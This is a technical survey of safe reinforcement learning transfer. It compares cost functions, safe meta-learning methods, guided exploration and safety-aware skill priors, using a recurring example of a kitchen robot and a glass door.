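These tests are hard for a penalty, whose size matters, but easy for a cost function, because the goals stayed in the same places and only their values changed. Under a hard constraint, multiplying the whole reward by a constant does not change which policy is best, so apart from the noisier movements, the target tasks were the same as the source tasks. The experiment also left out the rescaling that Hugessen and colleagues recommend. If the goal is worth seven times as much, making the correction seven times as large restores the balance between them.

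In a further test with a soft constraint in the first gridworld, the correction remained safe as the goal's value rose from 1 to 1.4, but it was unsafe from 1.6 upwards. The cost function was safe at every value tested, up to 2.

The last experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that earned reward for running but had to stay out of a region behind it. In the target task, the reward was 10% larger and the robot's observations were noisy. The correction again learned faster in the source task and then failed to prevent violations in the target task, where the cost function did better. This suggests the problem is not confined to grids, but the experiment used only three random seeds. It also changed the reward and the noise together, so it cannot show which caused the failures, and it used the basic version of the simplified method, without the additions that had improved its performance.

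### Finding the multiplier again

An agent that carries over a separate cost function still has to find a new multiplier, and finding it by trial and error can violate the constraint many times. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2022) instead estimates the multiplier from policies the agent has already learned.

Their method describes each step by a set of features, such as whether the agent picked up an object or entered a trap. A task's reward and cost are each a weighted sum of these features. For each old policy, the agent stores its successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of all the features under that policy. In a new task, the agent can calculate the old policy's expected reward and cost just by multiplying these totals by the new weights. This works because the tasks have the same dynamics.

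The agent can then search for the multiplier without acting. It starts with a multiplier of zero and picks the old policy with the best combination of reward and safety at that value. It raises the multiplier if this policy exceeds the limit, lowers it if the policy stays below the limit, and repeats. In the kitchen, the robot already knows how many plates each method breaks. Once it learns that stacking now earns 14 and carrying plates one at a time still earns 6, this procedure gives it the correct multiplier of 20 before it touches a plate.

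The agent scores every available action under each old policy, using the new multiplier, and takes the one with the highest score. Feng and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best policy for the new task. The bound grows with the error in the multiplier and the differences between the old and new rewards and constraints. It applies to the combined score of reward and safety, so it does not guarantee that the agent stays within its safety limit.

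They tested the method in a gridworld of four rooms with traps, on a simulated two-jointed arm and in Safety Gym. It generally had fewer failures than two transfer methods without an explicit constraint, one of which handled safety only by subtracting a penalty from the reward. In the four rooms, replacing the estimated multiplier with a fixed value of 0 or 1 led to more failures. Estimating the multiplier less often during an episode also increased failures, but the agent was still clearly safer than with either fixed value.

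This supports adjusting the multiplier in each task, but neither fixed value was the right one for an earlier task, so the experiment does not measure the harm from reusing an old multiplier. The method also requires that some mixture of the old policies satisfy the new limit, and Feng and colleagues have not extended their guarantee to randomised policies. On the robot's second chore, the method would find the right multiplier, but stacking and carrying singly would then score equally.

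### When the constraint depends on the old dynamics

A new multiplier can compensate for a new reward, but not for a cost function that gives the wrong expected costs under new dynamics. Yue and colleagues give an example with a soft constraint. Ignoring discounting, entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1, and the limit is 0.8. Any inferred cost above 0.8 explains why the expert stays out, so the learner might infer 0.85. In the target task, an attempt to enter the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The agent calculates an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and tries to enter, but the true expected cost is 0.9, which exceeds the limit.

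They also prove a bound on how much the agent loses, in combined reward and cost, when it uses an inferred cost function under new dynamics. The true constraint must be the same in both tasks, and every policy must have some chance of visiting each safe state. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{2}{k}\,\max\Big\{ \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^2 \sin^2\theta,\;\; \frac{2\varepsilon_1}{m} \Big\}.$$

In this formula, $e$ measures the error in the inferred cost, and $\theta$ is an angle that measures how different the two dynamics are. $\varepsilon_1$ is an upper bound on the loss under the new reward but the old dynamics, and $k$ and $m$ are constants that depend on the problem. The first term is zero if the dynamics are identical or the inferred cost is exactly right, so an accurate cost function matters more as the dynamics diverge. The bound gives little information about the size of the loss in practice.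 For a grid with 49 cells, eight actions, a discount of 0.7 and rewards up to 1, $m$ is so small that the second term is more than a billion times $\varepsilon_1$.

Qadri and colleagues show that even an ideal learner forbids every state from which failure was inevitable under the old dynamics, so more demonstrations under those dynamics would not necessarily make the inferred constraint suitable for the new ones. Control engineers call this set of states the backward reachable tube. It contains every state from which no action can guarantee the agent's safety under worst-case disturbances such as wind.

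For example, suppose a robot rolls towards a glass door at 1 metre per second. On a dry floor it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 centimetres to stop. On a wet floor it can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre. A constraint learned on the dry floor forbids that speed within 25 centimetres of the door. On the wet floor, a robot 50 centimetres away satisfies this constraint but can no longer avoid the door. The robot could learn to brake earlier, because hitting the door also violates the constraint, but it might hit the door several times first.

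The simulated cars in the paper differ in a similar way. Both move forward at 0.6 units per second by default, and wind can push them by up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5, so it can reverse at 0.9, fast enough to back away from an obstacle against any wind. The other car can change its speed by only 0.7, so it can reverse at just 0.1, and wind from behind can carry it into an obstacle unless it turns away in time. Qadri and colleagues computed each car's tube with a standard numerical solver that was given the obstacle's location. The constraints they inferred from demonstrations resembled these tubes, with errors where the demonstrations were sparse.

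The cost function's success in the gridworld is therefore weak evidence that it would transfer between robots with different brakes. An agent on a grid has no momentum and can usually turn away at the last moment, so its tube is almost the same as the set of forbidden cells, even when the rate of random moves doubles.

Qadri and colleagues suggest defining the constraint using features that do not depend on the dynamics. In the glass door example, contact with the door is such a feature because it means the same on any floor, whereas a rule about speed and distance depends on the floor. A constraint on contact alone would transfer from the dry floor to the wet one, but it would give the robot no advance warning, so the robot would have to learn its new braking distance.

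## Can an agent learn to adapt safely to a new task after little experience?

Meta-reinforcement learning has an agent practise adapting to many tasks, to prepare it to adapt to a new one after little experience. For example, a robot that must not touch a glass door has to learn its braking distance again on every new floor, and it may need only a few trials if it has already practised on many floors. Some methods can keep the agent within its constraint while it adapts, but their guarantees hold only if the new task resembles the training tasks, and the methods with the strictest guarantees can require a lot of experience.

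A standard version is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, describe with two formulas:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta), \qquad\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_i\big[ L_i(\theta_i') \big].$$

In the inner loop (left formula), the agent starts from the parameters $\theta$ and takes a step of size $\alpha$ to reduce its loss $L_i$ on task $i$. The outer loop (right formula) searches for the $\theta$ from which the agent does best on average after adapting. Its performance before adapting does not count.

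Suppose half of the training floors are dry, where the robot needs 25 centimetres to stop, and half are wet, where it needs 1 metre. After each trial, the robot can move its braking point by at most 40 centimetres. If the outer loop scores only the braking point after one adjustment, it will set the initial braking point about 62 centimetres from the door, because the robot can reach both correct distances from there. But on a wet floor, the robot will hit the door on its first trial. An initial braking point of 1 metre avoids the door on both floors, although the robot needs two adjustments on a dry floor instead of one.

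The constraint has to cover the starting policy and every policy the agent tries while adapting. A constraint on the adapted policy alone would not prevent the collision, because the adapted policy is safe on both floors when the agent starts from 62 centimetres.

### Constraints on the adapted policy

Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, use constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in both loops. CPO improves a policy in small steps. In the form that their experiments use, each inner step from parameters $\phi$ to $\phi'$ solves

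$$\max_{\phi'} \; g^\top(\phi' - \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12 \|\phi' - \phi\|^2 \le \delta, \quad b + a^\top(\phi' - \phi) \le 0.$$

Here $g$ and $a$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $b$ is the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit. The first condition keeps the step small enough for these gradients to remain informative. The second requires the predicted cost to be within the limit. If no small step can achieve that, the algorithm just reduces the cost, without regard to reward.

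The outer loop takes the same kind of step on $\theta$, using the reward and cost of the adapted policies. This requires computing how a small change in the starting point would alter the result of every inner step. In each round of training, the agent samples five tasks and takes five inner steps on each.

The outer constraint uses the average cost over the sampled tasks, so adapted policies that break 0.1 plates in one kitchen and 0.3 in another would meet a limit of 0.2. Cho and Sun argue that the starting policy's reward never falls from one round to the next and that the same reasoning applies to cost. This argument relies on a measure of distance between policies that their software could not handle. They used the distance between parameters instead, and acknowledge that this can compromise the guarantee. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable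 Test-Time Safety*, also point out that the method does not address the safety of exploration during the test.

The experiments are informative because they tested the method on tasks outside the training range. In one, a simulated robot had to run in a circle without leaving a safe region. The circle's radius was between 1.0 and 1.5 in training and between 2.0 and 2.5 in testing. In another, a car had to avoid 3 to 7 hazards in training and 7 to 12 in testing, and its cost limit fell from 10 to 5. Across three random seeds, the method adapted to the stricter limit, while the comparison methods were unstable or exceeded it. The policy networks had hidden layers of only 32 and 16 units. Cho and Sun report that performance is unstable on tasks with many dimensions.

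How much the earlier tasks help should depend on how similar they are. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for tasks that arrive one at a time. Within each task, the agent increases its reward while it meets the constraint and reduces its cost when it does not. After each task, an outer algorithm adjusts the starting policy and the learning rate. If the agent takes $M$ learning steps on each of $T$ tasks, its average loss of reward and its average violation are both at most of the order of

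$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T} + D^2}, \qquad D^2 = \min_{\phi} \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t^* \,\|\, \phi) \big].$$

$D^2$ measures how far the best policies $\pi_t^*$ for the tasks are from the single starting policy $\phi$ that is closest to them overall. This simple version assumes that the best policy for each task becomes known after the task. A more practical version uses the policy the agent actually learned and adds a term for the resulting errors.

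For example, suppose each task is a single choice between passing a table on the left and passing it on the right. If left is always best, $D^2$ is zero. If left is best in half of the tasks and right in the other half, the best starting policy chooses at random and $D^2$ is 0.69. Ignoring constants, going from 10 tasks to 1,000 reduces the bound by 83% in the first case but by only 13% in the second. When tasks are dissimilar, the agent has to rely on more learning within each task, and it needs four times as many steps to halve the bound.

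This definition of similarity compares the best policies rather than the constraints. The ten maze tasks that Kim and colleagues used had the same walls, but the best routes led to different goals. By this measure, the tasks may be quite dissimilar even though they share a constraint.

The bound also does not guarantee safe adaptation. It applies to the agent's policy at the end of each task, and caution on one task can offset a violation on another. The starting policy must also give every action a minimum probability in every state, because the divergence would be infinite if the policy never tried the best action. The agent would therefore occasionally take unsafe actions, such as a kitchen robot letting go of a plate in mid-air.

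### Safety at every step

In Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the starting policy must itself be safe on every task in the training distribution. Each adaptation step then has to lead from one safe policy to another. With a single constraint, the new policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big( f_\phi(s,a) + \tfrac1\eta \big( A_r(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a) \big) \Big).$$

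The function $f_\phi$ contains the starting policy's preferences. $A_r$ and $A_c$ measure how much more reward and cost an action brings than the policy's average action in that state. $u$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and a larger $\eta$ makes the step smaller. The update increases the preference for an action if its extra reward is greater than $u$ times its extra cost. Because the update has this explicit form, the outer loop need not differentiate through an optimisation problem. Xu and Zhu report up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing.

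In their guarantee, the designer divides an amount $B$, which depends on the task distribution, into two parts, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. The starting policy may exceed each task's limit by up to $\delta$, and after one adaptation step, the new policy also exceeds it by at most $\delta$. The bound on lost reward compares the new policy with the best policy that stays $\varepsilon$ below the limit, and subtracts a term for the variation among tasks.

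In the first kitchen chore, where the limit is 0.2 plates, suppose $B$ is 0.05. If the designer sets $\delta$ to zero for strict safety, the robot is compared with a policy that breaks 0.15 plates and earns 6.5. If she sets $\delta$ to 0.05, it is compared with the best policy within the true limit, which earns 7, but the robot may break 0.25 plates. Only the first choice keeps the robot safe at every step. A wider range of kitchens would presumably make $B$ larger, so strict safety would give up more reward.

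Xu and Zhu tested the method on three simulated walking robots and three navigation tasks. Their graphs cover up to 15 adaptation steps and show the highest cost across all test tasks as well as the average. They report strict compliance with the constraints. However, Ni and Kamgarpour note that the theoretical guarantee assumes the test task is known. Applying the formula on a new floor requires information about how each action affects reward and cost there, which in practice the robot has to estimate from its first trials. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) presents a method that aims to keep the agent safe throughout learning when tasks arrive in sequence. It uses a second reinforcement learning algorithm to choose the starting point for each new task.

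Ni and Kamgarpour do not assume that the task is known. During training in a simulator, their algorithm collects a set of candidate policies, each nearly optimal for one of the training tasks. It also finds one safe policy that meets the constraint with some margin on every training task. In a new task, the agent begins with the safe policy alone. It then picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward and, before each episode, decides at random whether to run the candidate or the safe policy. The candidate's share of the episodes grows in stages. If the average reward or cost differs too much from the values predicted in training, the agent discards the candidate and starts again with the next one.

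At first, the agent uses the candidate policy so rarely that it would meet its constraint even if the candidate were as bad as possible. Suppose the safe policy is to carry plates one at a time, which breaks an average of 0.1 plates per evening, and a candidate could at worst break all twenty. The robot can then try the candidate on about one evening in 200 and still break no more than 0.2 plates per evening on average. Ni and Kamgarpour's rule uses the same reasoning but leaves a larger margin. Because the constraint limits only the expected cost, the robot may still break all twenty plates in one evening.

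The safety proof also requires a lot of experience. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the safe policy's margin is a tenth of the largest possible value, and the planned run is 100,000 episodes. For a confidence of a little over 90%, the agent must run the safe policy about 63,000 times under the published rule before it tries a candidate. With the same margin, the theorem requires training tasks so dense that nearly every new task is within about 0.00065 of one of them. This distance is the largest difference between two tasks in any of their rewards, costs, starting conditions or dynamics.

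This slowness is partly unavoidable. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, in the hardest cases, no algorithm can find a safe and nearly optimal policy with substantially less data. The amount needed depends on how many small neighbourhoods it takes to cover nearly all the tasks, whereas for safe algorithms that learn from scratch it typically depends on the number of states and actions. Prior training therefore helps most when the tasks are concentrated around a typical case. If the tasks vary evenly in many independent ways, the number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of those ways, and prior training helps little.

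The experiment used a seven-by-seven gridworld in which tasks differed only in how often the agent made a random move. The best policy took a shortcut between unsafe cells when there was little noise and a longer route along the edge when there was more. Any policy that is safe at the highest noise level is also safe at lower ones, so every method started from the best policy for the noisiest grid. On ten test tasks, Xu and Zhu's method stayed within the limit and lost about half as much reward while learning as the best alternative. The other methods also explored safely, so the experiment shows an advantage in learning speed but not in safety.

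### Working out which task it is

A robot can learn about a floor without risking a collision if it taps its brakes while it is still far from the door. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, build this idea into the safety estimate. They define safety as a function of the physical state $x$ and the agent's belief $b$, which gives the probability of each possible task. For an action $u$, the probability of staying safe forever is

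$$Q(x,b,u) = g(x) \sum_{o} P(o \mid x,b,u)\, V(x',b'), \qquad V(x,b) = \max_u Q(x,b,u).$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise, and $o$ is what the agent observes next. That observation determines the next state $x'$ and, through Bayes' rule, the new belief $b'$.

In one example, the robot is rolling towards the door at 1 metre per second and estimates a 70% chance that the floor is dry. At 1.5 metres from the door, it can tap its brakes, find out whether the floor is wet and still stop in time, so its probability of staying safe is 1. If it rolls on to 50 centimetres without testing the floor, the probability falls to 0.7, because from there it can stop only on a dry floor. The equation therefore favours an early test, even though the reward has no term for exploration.

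In practice, a neural network summarises the agent's recent experience as an estimate of the task. A safety critic takes this estimate as input and determines when a second policy, trained only for safety, should take over, much as in Recovery RL. All the networks stay fixed in the new task, so the agent adapts only through changes in the estimate. A critic without such an estimate, like SQRL's, gives an action the same rating on every floor if the state looks the same. The critic that uses the estimate also applies a discount, so it predicts the probability of staying safe until a random end point instead of forever.

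Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah. One benchmark has only two tasks, running forwards and backwards, with a speed limit of 6. In the other, the robot has to match a target speed between 0 and 3 but may not exceed 1.5. The robot trained on 100 target speeds and was tested on 30 others. Violations were close to zero in both benchmarks, with three random seeds. A comparison method that limited only the expected cost had fewer violations than an unconstrained one, but not close to zero. Li and colleagues left the three methods by Cho and Sun, Khattar and colleagues, and Xu and Zhu out of the comparison because they could not get satisfactory performance from them with the same amount of experience.

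These experiments leave the central idea largely untested. The robot's body and speed limit were the same in every task, and only the reward changed. The same movements were therefore safe in every task, and the agent could have learned the speed limit without working out which task it was in. A better test would vary the friction or motor power without telling the agent.

In *Safe In-context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and Bozkurt (2025) also use a growing record of experience instead of retraining the network. They say this kind of learning can adapt to tasks outside the training distribution, and they add a method that encourages the agent to stay within a cost limit as it adapts.

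### A safety critic that adapts

Luo and colleagues apply meta-learning to the safety critic instead of the policy. They study tasks in which the dynamics change but the forbidden states do not, for example when a robot must keep its head off the floor after a joint loses power. They note that the robot often cannot detect such changes until it moves.

MESA has three phases. First, the critic learns from recorded data on several training environments, using the two loops of MAML. The outer loop favours a critic that becomes accurate after a few updates. Second, the critic adapts to the new environment using a small recorded dataset, which also trains a recovery policy. Third, the agent learns its task in that environment, using the critic and the recovery policy as in Recovery RL. The critic initially overestimates the risk of violations because much of its data came from them, but it continues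 to learn during this phase and the overestimate shrinks as the agent practises.

The main comparison was with a critic that learned from all the training data pooled, without the two loops, and then adapted to the same small dataset. Across five simulated domains, with five random seeds, MESA reduced violations by up to a factor of two compared with earlier methods. On two navigation tasks, it was only slightly better than the pooled critic, probably because the changes in dynamics hardly affected which actions were safe. Its advantage was much larger for HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant when a joint had lost power.

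This is compatible with the bound by Khattar and colleagues, even though that bound improves as tasks become more similar. Similar tasks make adaptation easier for any method that uses earlier experience, but meta-learning has the greatest advantage over simple pooling when the tasks differ enough that no single critic fits them all.

MESA's violation counts begin only in the third phase, so they exclude violations in the small dataset collected earlier from the new environment. For HalfCheetah, that dataset contained 40,000 steps and about 2,400 violations. A quarter of the data gave similar performance, but would still include about 600 violations if they were evenly spread. With an eighth or less, performance deteriorated. If records of accidents with the damaged robot already exist, they can be used instead of causing new ones. Otherwise, someone has to let the robot fall hundreds of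 times to collect the data before the safe part of the learning begins.

### What the methods assume

All of these methods involve violations during training, either in a simulator or in records of past accidents. They differ in what they need after training and in how much of the adaptation their guarantees cover.

| Method | What it carries over | Needs one policy that is safe on every task | What the guarantee covers |
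|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun | Starting policy | No | Average cost after adaptation, weakened by the substitution |
| Khattar and colleagues | Starting policy and learning rate | No | Average violation after adaptation |
| Xu and Zhu | Starting policy | Yes | Expected cost at every step, if the task is known |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Safe policy and candidates | Yes | Expected cost of every policy it runs, with high probability |
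| Li and colleagues | Safety critic, policies and task estimator | No | The exact safety values, but not the learned ones |
| Luo and colleagues | Safety critic | No | None |

The agent must also observe costs in the new task or have records that contain them, because none of these methods infers a missing constraint from demonstrations. The signal's level of detail also matters. Li and colleagues tell the agent how far it is from the speed limit, so it can learn from a near miss. In MESA, each state either violates the constraint or does not, so the agent gets no direct signal from a near miss.

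The most restrictive assumption is that the new task comes from the training distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour prove their result only for such tasks and leave other cases to future work. Li and colleagues likewise drew their test speeds from the training range.

Cho and Sun's test with larger circles and additional hazards is one of the few outside that range, and Luo and colleagues ran two more with MESA. They trained on poles with lengths between 0.4 and 0.8 and tested on a pole of length 1, where MESA did about as well as the best alternative. They also trained HalfCheetah's critic on joints with no power and tested it on joints with 50% to 95% of normal power. There, MESA had fewer violations than the pooled critic and performed the task better. These results are encouraging, but the partial faults were milder than the ones in training, and MESA again had access to recorded data from the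 new environment. There is less evidence of this kind for the methods with the strongest guarantees during adaptation.

A robot that has trained only on dry and wet floors could hit the door on an icy one. Suppose it needs 2 metres to stop on ice. A starting policy that brakes 1 metre from the door was safe on every training floor, but it causes a collision on the first icy trial. Ni and Kamgarpour's agent would probably detect that its costs did not match the predictions and discard one candidate after another. Meanwhile, it would keep running the policy it had treated as safe, even though that policy fails on ice. The published algorithm does not specify what to do when no candidates remain.

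An agent that relies on beliefs about its task cannot identify a task to which it initially assigns zero probability, because Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the agent observes. If a robot's prior gives ice zero probability, the robot may assign high probability to the floor being wet and brake too late. A neural network that estimates the task could make the same mistake if its training never required it to represent ice.

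Adding icy floors to the training distribution would prevent the first collision but make the robot more cautious elsewhere. A starting policy that is safe on all three floors has to brake at 2 metres, eight times the distance it needs on a dry floor. For some sets of tasks, no useful policy is safe on all of them. For example, if a car must keep left in some countries and right in others, and doesn't know which rule applies, it can be sure of being safe only by staying parked. Under Ni and Kamgarpour's rule, the car would find out which side is correct by occasionally driving on a side it had not checked.

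## Can a safe policy or a set of safe skills be transferred instead?

Ni and Kamgarpour's agent begins each new task with a policy that was safe on every training task, so it can act before it has learned anything about the new one. An agent that has only a cost function must still find a safe policy by trial and error, because the function specifies what to avoid but not how to act. It can also be easier to collect examples of safe behaviour than to write a rule that defines it. As Slack, Chow and colleagues point out in *SAFER* (2022), a household robot can misuse a knife or a cast-iron pot in so many ways that it is hard to write a function that detects them all.

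A policy for one task rarely accomplishes another, so researchers have tried two alternatives. One is to transfer a policy trained only to explore safely while a second policy learns the task. The other is to transfer a set of skills that a new policy can recombine. Both can greatly reduce violations when the goal changes, but they are less reliable when the dynamics change and give little protection against new kinds of hazard.

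Knight and Achiam (2020) posed an early version of the problem in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent learns a general, safe policy in a low-stakes environment, then has to keep to its constraints in a more complex, high-stakes one. Their example was a robot that uses vision to avoid obstacles.

### A guide and a student

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, train two policies. The guide learns to explore safely in a controlled setting such as a simulator, and the student learns the target task with the guide's help.

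The guide's training provides costs but no task reward, because the designer may not know the target task yet. Without any reward, the guide could meet its constraint by standing still, which would be useless to a student. The guide therefore earns a reward for the distance it moves at each step and a bonus for varied actions. A guide trained with only the bonus was also safe, but it covered less ground, and its students needed more training to find good policies.

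Once the target task is known, the student starts to learn it. At each step, its reward is

$$r_t + \beta \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward and $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier on cost. The second term penalises actions that the guide would rarely take. If the student exceeds the cost limit, $\beta$ rises and the student imitates the guide more closely. As the student becomes safe, $\beta$ falls and the task reward matters more. Students learned more slowly when the weight on imitation was fixed or shrank on a set schedule.

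During this training, the algorithm also chooses which policy controls the robot. In the more successful version, the student starts each episode, and the guide takes over after the first cost for the rest of the episode. The student learns from the guide's actions as well as its own. In the other version, the guide acts most of the time at first, then steadily less. That version exceeded the limit on the two harder benchmarks.

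The method suits soft constraints because the guide takes over only after a violation. In the kitchen, the robot would break a plate before the guide took over. With a limit of 0.2 plates per evening, this is acceptable only if it happens on fewer than one evening in five. The experiments had much looser limits of 5, 8 or 25 unsafe steps in an episode of up to 1,000 steps, so the guide usually had time to take over before the student exceeded the limit.

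The benchmarks were three navigation tasks in Safety Gym. In the easiest, the robot had to reach a fixed goal and avoid one fixed hazard. In the next, the goal moved between episodes, but four hazards and four vases stayed in place. In the hardest, the goal, eight hazards and a vase all moved. Across ten random seeds, the guided student's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all three tasks. Agents that learned from scratch exceeded it early on, and on the hardest task they never became safe. In an earlier version of the work, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) make the slightly weaker claim that the method almost completely prevents violations.

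Fine-tuning a pretrained policy worked much less well. Yang and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on the guide's exploration task, then continued training them on the target task. This gave no obvious improvement over learning from scratch, except for one algorithm on the easiest task, and sometimes made the final policy worse. The agent whose pretraining included estimates of future reward had particular trouble adapting, probably because those estimates were for the wrong reward. Fine-tuning a pretrained walking policy did work in the SQRL experiments, but the new goal was only to walk slightly faster.

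The student also needs to practise acting for itself. Training was safe when the guide chose every action, but the student did not learn a good safe policy. It did learn one when it chose every action itself, but it exceeded the limit early in training. Another method, which had help from an expert already trained on the target task, was also safe throughout training, but the policy it produced was not safe without the expert.

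### What the guide's safety depends on

The guide has no sensor for the goal. In the target task, it receives the same information about hazards as before, and a mapping removes everything else. Yang and colleagues prove that any policy that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task if the two tasks have the same actions, the source task's cost limit is no higher than the target's, and the information that the mapping removes does not affect expected future costs.

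The last condition allows the goal to change but not the way actions lead to costs, so a guide that learned to carry dry plates is not guaranteed to be safe with wet ones. The theorem also covers only the guide, so it does not ensure that the student is safe before its first violation. The evidence for that part of the method comes from experiments in which the source and target tasks differed only in the goal and the goal sensor.

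### Training a guide for different dynamics

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use almost the same method but allow the target dynamics to differ from the source. They disturb the guide's actions while it trains, so that it learns to stay safe when its actions do not have quite the effect it intended. The disturbance is either random noise or the choice of an adversary that tries to raise the cost. In both cases, the robot carries out the mixture

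$$(1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{guide}} + \alpha\, a_{\text{disturbance}}.$$

They also test a bonus for varied actions as a third way to make the guide robust.

In the glass door example, a disturbance can stand in for a different floor. On a dry floor, the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Suppose the adversary always pushes it forward with the same strength. The net braking is then $2(1-\alpha) - 2\alpha = 2 - 4\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.375$, this is 0.5, the braking rate on the wet floor, so the guide learns to brake 1 metre from the door without training on a wet floor. To prepare for ice, where the robot needs 2 metres, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.44, which is close to the value of 0.5 at which the robot could not brake at all.

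A theorem supports the approach. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the source dynamics and any dynamics possible in the target task. If a guide is safe in the source task under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the original, it is also safe in the target task. This is almost true by definition, but the condition is hard to meet. The designer does not know $\delta$ in advance, and there is no general formula for how much noise a given $\delta$ requires. If $\delta$ is large, there may be no policy that is safe under all these dynamics, or the only safe policies may be ones that stand still.

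Zubia and colleagues tested the guides in three navigation tasks with 64 combinations of robot mass and friction, each ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times its original value. The table shows results for a guide trained with 29% random noise. The last two columns show how far a student's cost in its first epoch (the first block of training) was above or below the cost of learning from scratch. These students sampled their actions from a learned distribution.

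| Source task | Cost limit | Guide's worst cost, no noise | Guide's worst cost, 29% noise | Student's cost, worst case | Student's cost, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 5 | 805 | 3 | +195% | −19% |
| 5 hazards | 8 | 863 | 96 | +86% | −64% |
| 8 hazards, 8 vases | 25 | 537 | 859 | +127% | −41% |

In the simplest task, noise turned a guide that failed badly under some dynamics into one that was safe under all of them. In the other two tasks, no guide stayed within the limit even on average across the 64 combinations, whatever the kind or amount of disturbance. More noise did not consistently help, but the figures come from a single batch of guides, which is not enough to determine which amount is best.

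A robust guide also did not ensure a safe start for the student. In the simplest task, the guide's cost never exceeded 3.2, but under the worst dynamics its student's cost was almost three times that of an agent learning from scratch. With every guide in the study, students of this type had a worse start than agents learning from scratch under at least one combination of mass and friction. One possible reason is that the student acts first, so the guide often takes over when the robot is already inside a hazard. A guide that has learned to stay out of hazards may have had little training in leaving them.

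Students that always choose the same action in a given state did better with the same guide. In the worst case, their first-epoch costs were 16% to 63% lower than when learning from scratch. Zubia and colleagues added heavy noise to these students' actions because they otherwise tended to repeat an action until they reached a state from which the guide could not rescue them.

The most favourable result comes from following one student through its whole training on a robot with 50% more mass and half the friction, a combination that was especially hard for the guides on average. With the robust guide, the student was safe almost from the start and earned more reward early on than a student with an ordinary guide. Nearly safe transfer to quite different dynamics is therefore possible, but this is a single setting, and the same guide did much worse under other combinations of mass and friction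 in the first-epoch tests.

### Why safe demonstrations may not produce safe skills

A guide keeps a robot safe but contributes nothing specific to the new task. A robot that has learned many household chores can also reuse helpful movements, such as gripping a pot. A skill prior stores these movements as a probability distribution that favours useful actions, and a new policy learns to choose among them.

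Slack and colleagues found that a prior trained only on safe, successful demonstrations can rate unsafe actions as likely. Such training raises the probability of the demonstrated actions but gives the model no information about which other actions are dangerous. In an unfamiliar state, the model has to extrapolate, and models of this type are known to give high probabilities to data unlike anything in their training. PARROT, an earlier method trained only on safe and successful data, rated many unsafe actions in a held-out set as likely.

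SAFER also trains on unsafe examples. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[ \log p(a \mid s,c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s,c) \big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( q(c \mid \Lambda) \,\|\, p(c) \big).$$

The first term raises the probability of safe actions $a$, and the second lowers that of unsafe ones. This is a contrastive loss, because the model learns from the difference between the two groups. The safety variable $c$ is a short summary of the situation that a network infers from recent camera images $\Lambda$. It lets the prior assign the same movement different probabilities in different situations. For example, a robot may safely drop a sponge but not a hot pot, and an animal that has just left the camera's view may still be nearby. The last term keeps $c$ close to a simple standard distribution $p(c)$, which stabilises training.

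In a new task, the prior stays fixed. The new policy chooses an abstract action $z$, which the prior converts into a movement suited to the current state and safety variable. Values of $z$ near zero should correspond to movements that are likely under the prior, so the designer can exclude risky movements by restricting $z$ to a range around zero. Slack and colleagues prove that some such range contains only safe actions if every safe action is already much more likely under the prior than any unsafe one. In the experiments, they chose a range in which up to 15% of recorded actions were unsafe. On one task, a much tighter range reduced violations but kept the robot from exploring enough to succeed.

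### Results on the grasping tasks

The researchers based the tests on the game Operation, in which players remove objects from containers without touching the sides. A simulated arm worked from camera images, and any contact with the container was a violation. They built 40 such tasks, collected labelled data from them with a scripted controller, and evaluated SAFER on six of the more complex ones. The table gives success rates and the number of violations over 50,000 steps of learning.

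| Task | Success, PARROT | Success, SAFER | Violations, from scratch | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 21% | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 |
| 2 | 13% | 87% | 876 | 307 | 51 |
| 3 | 26% | 89% | 1,055 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 16% | 28% | 2,736 | 541 | 455 |
| 5 | 34% | 54% | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 |
| 6 | 6% | 83% | 756 | 932 | 7 |

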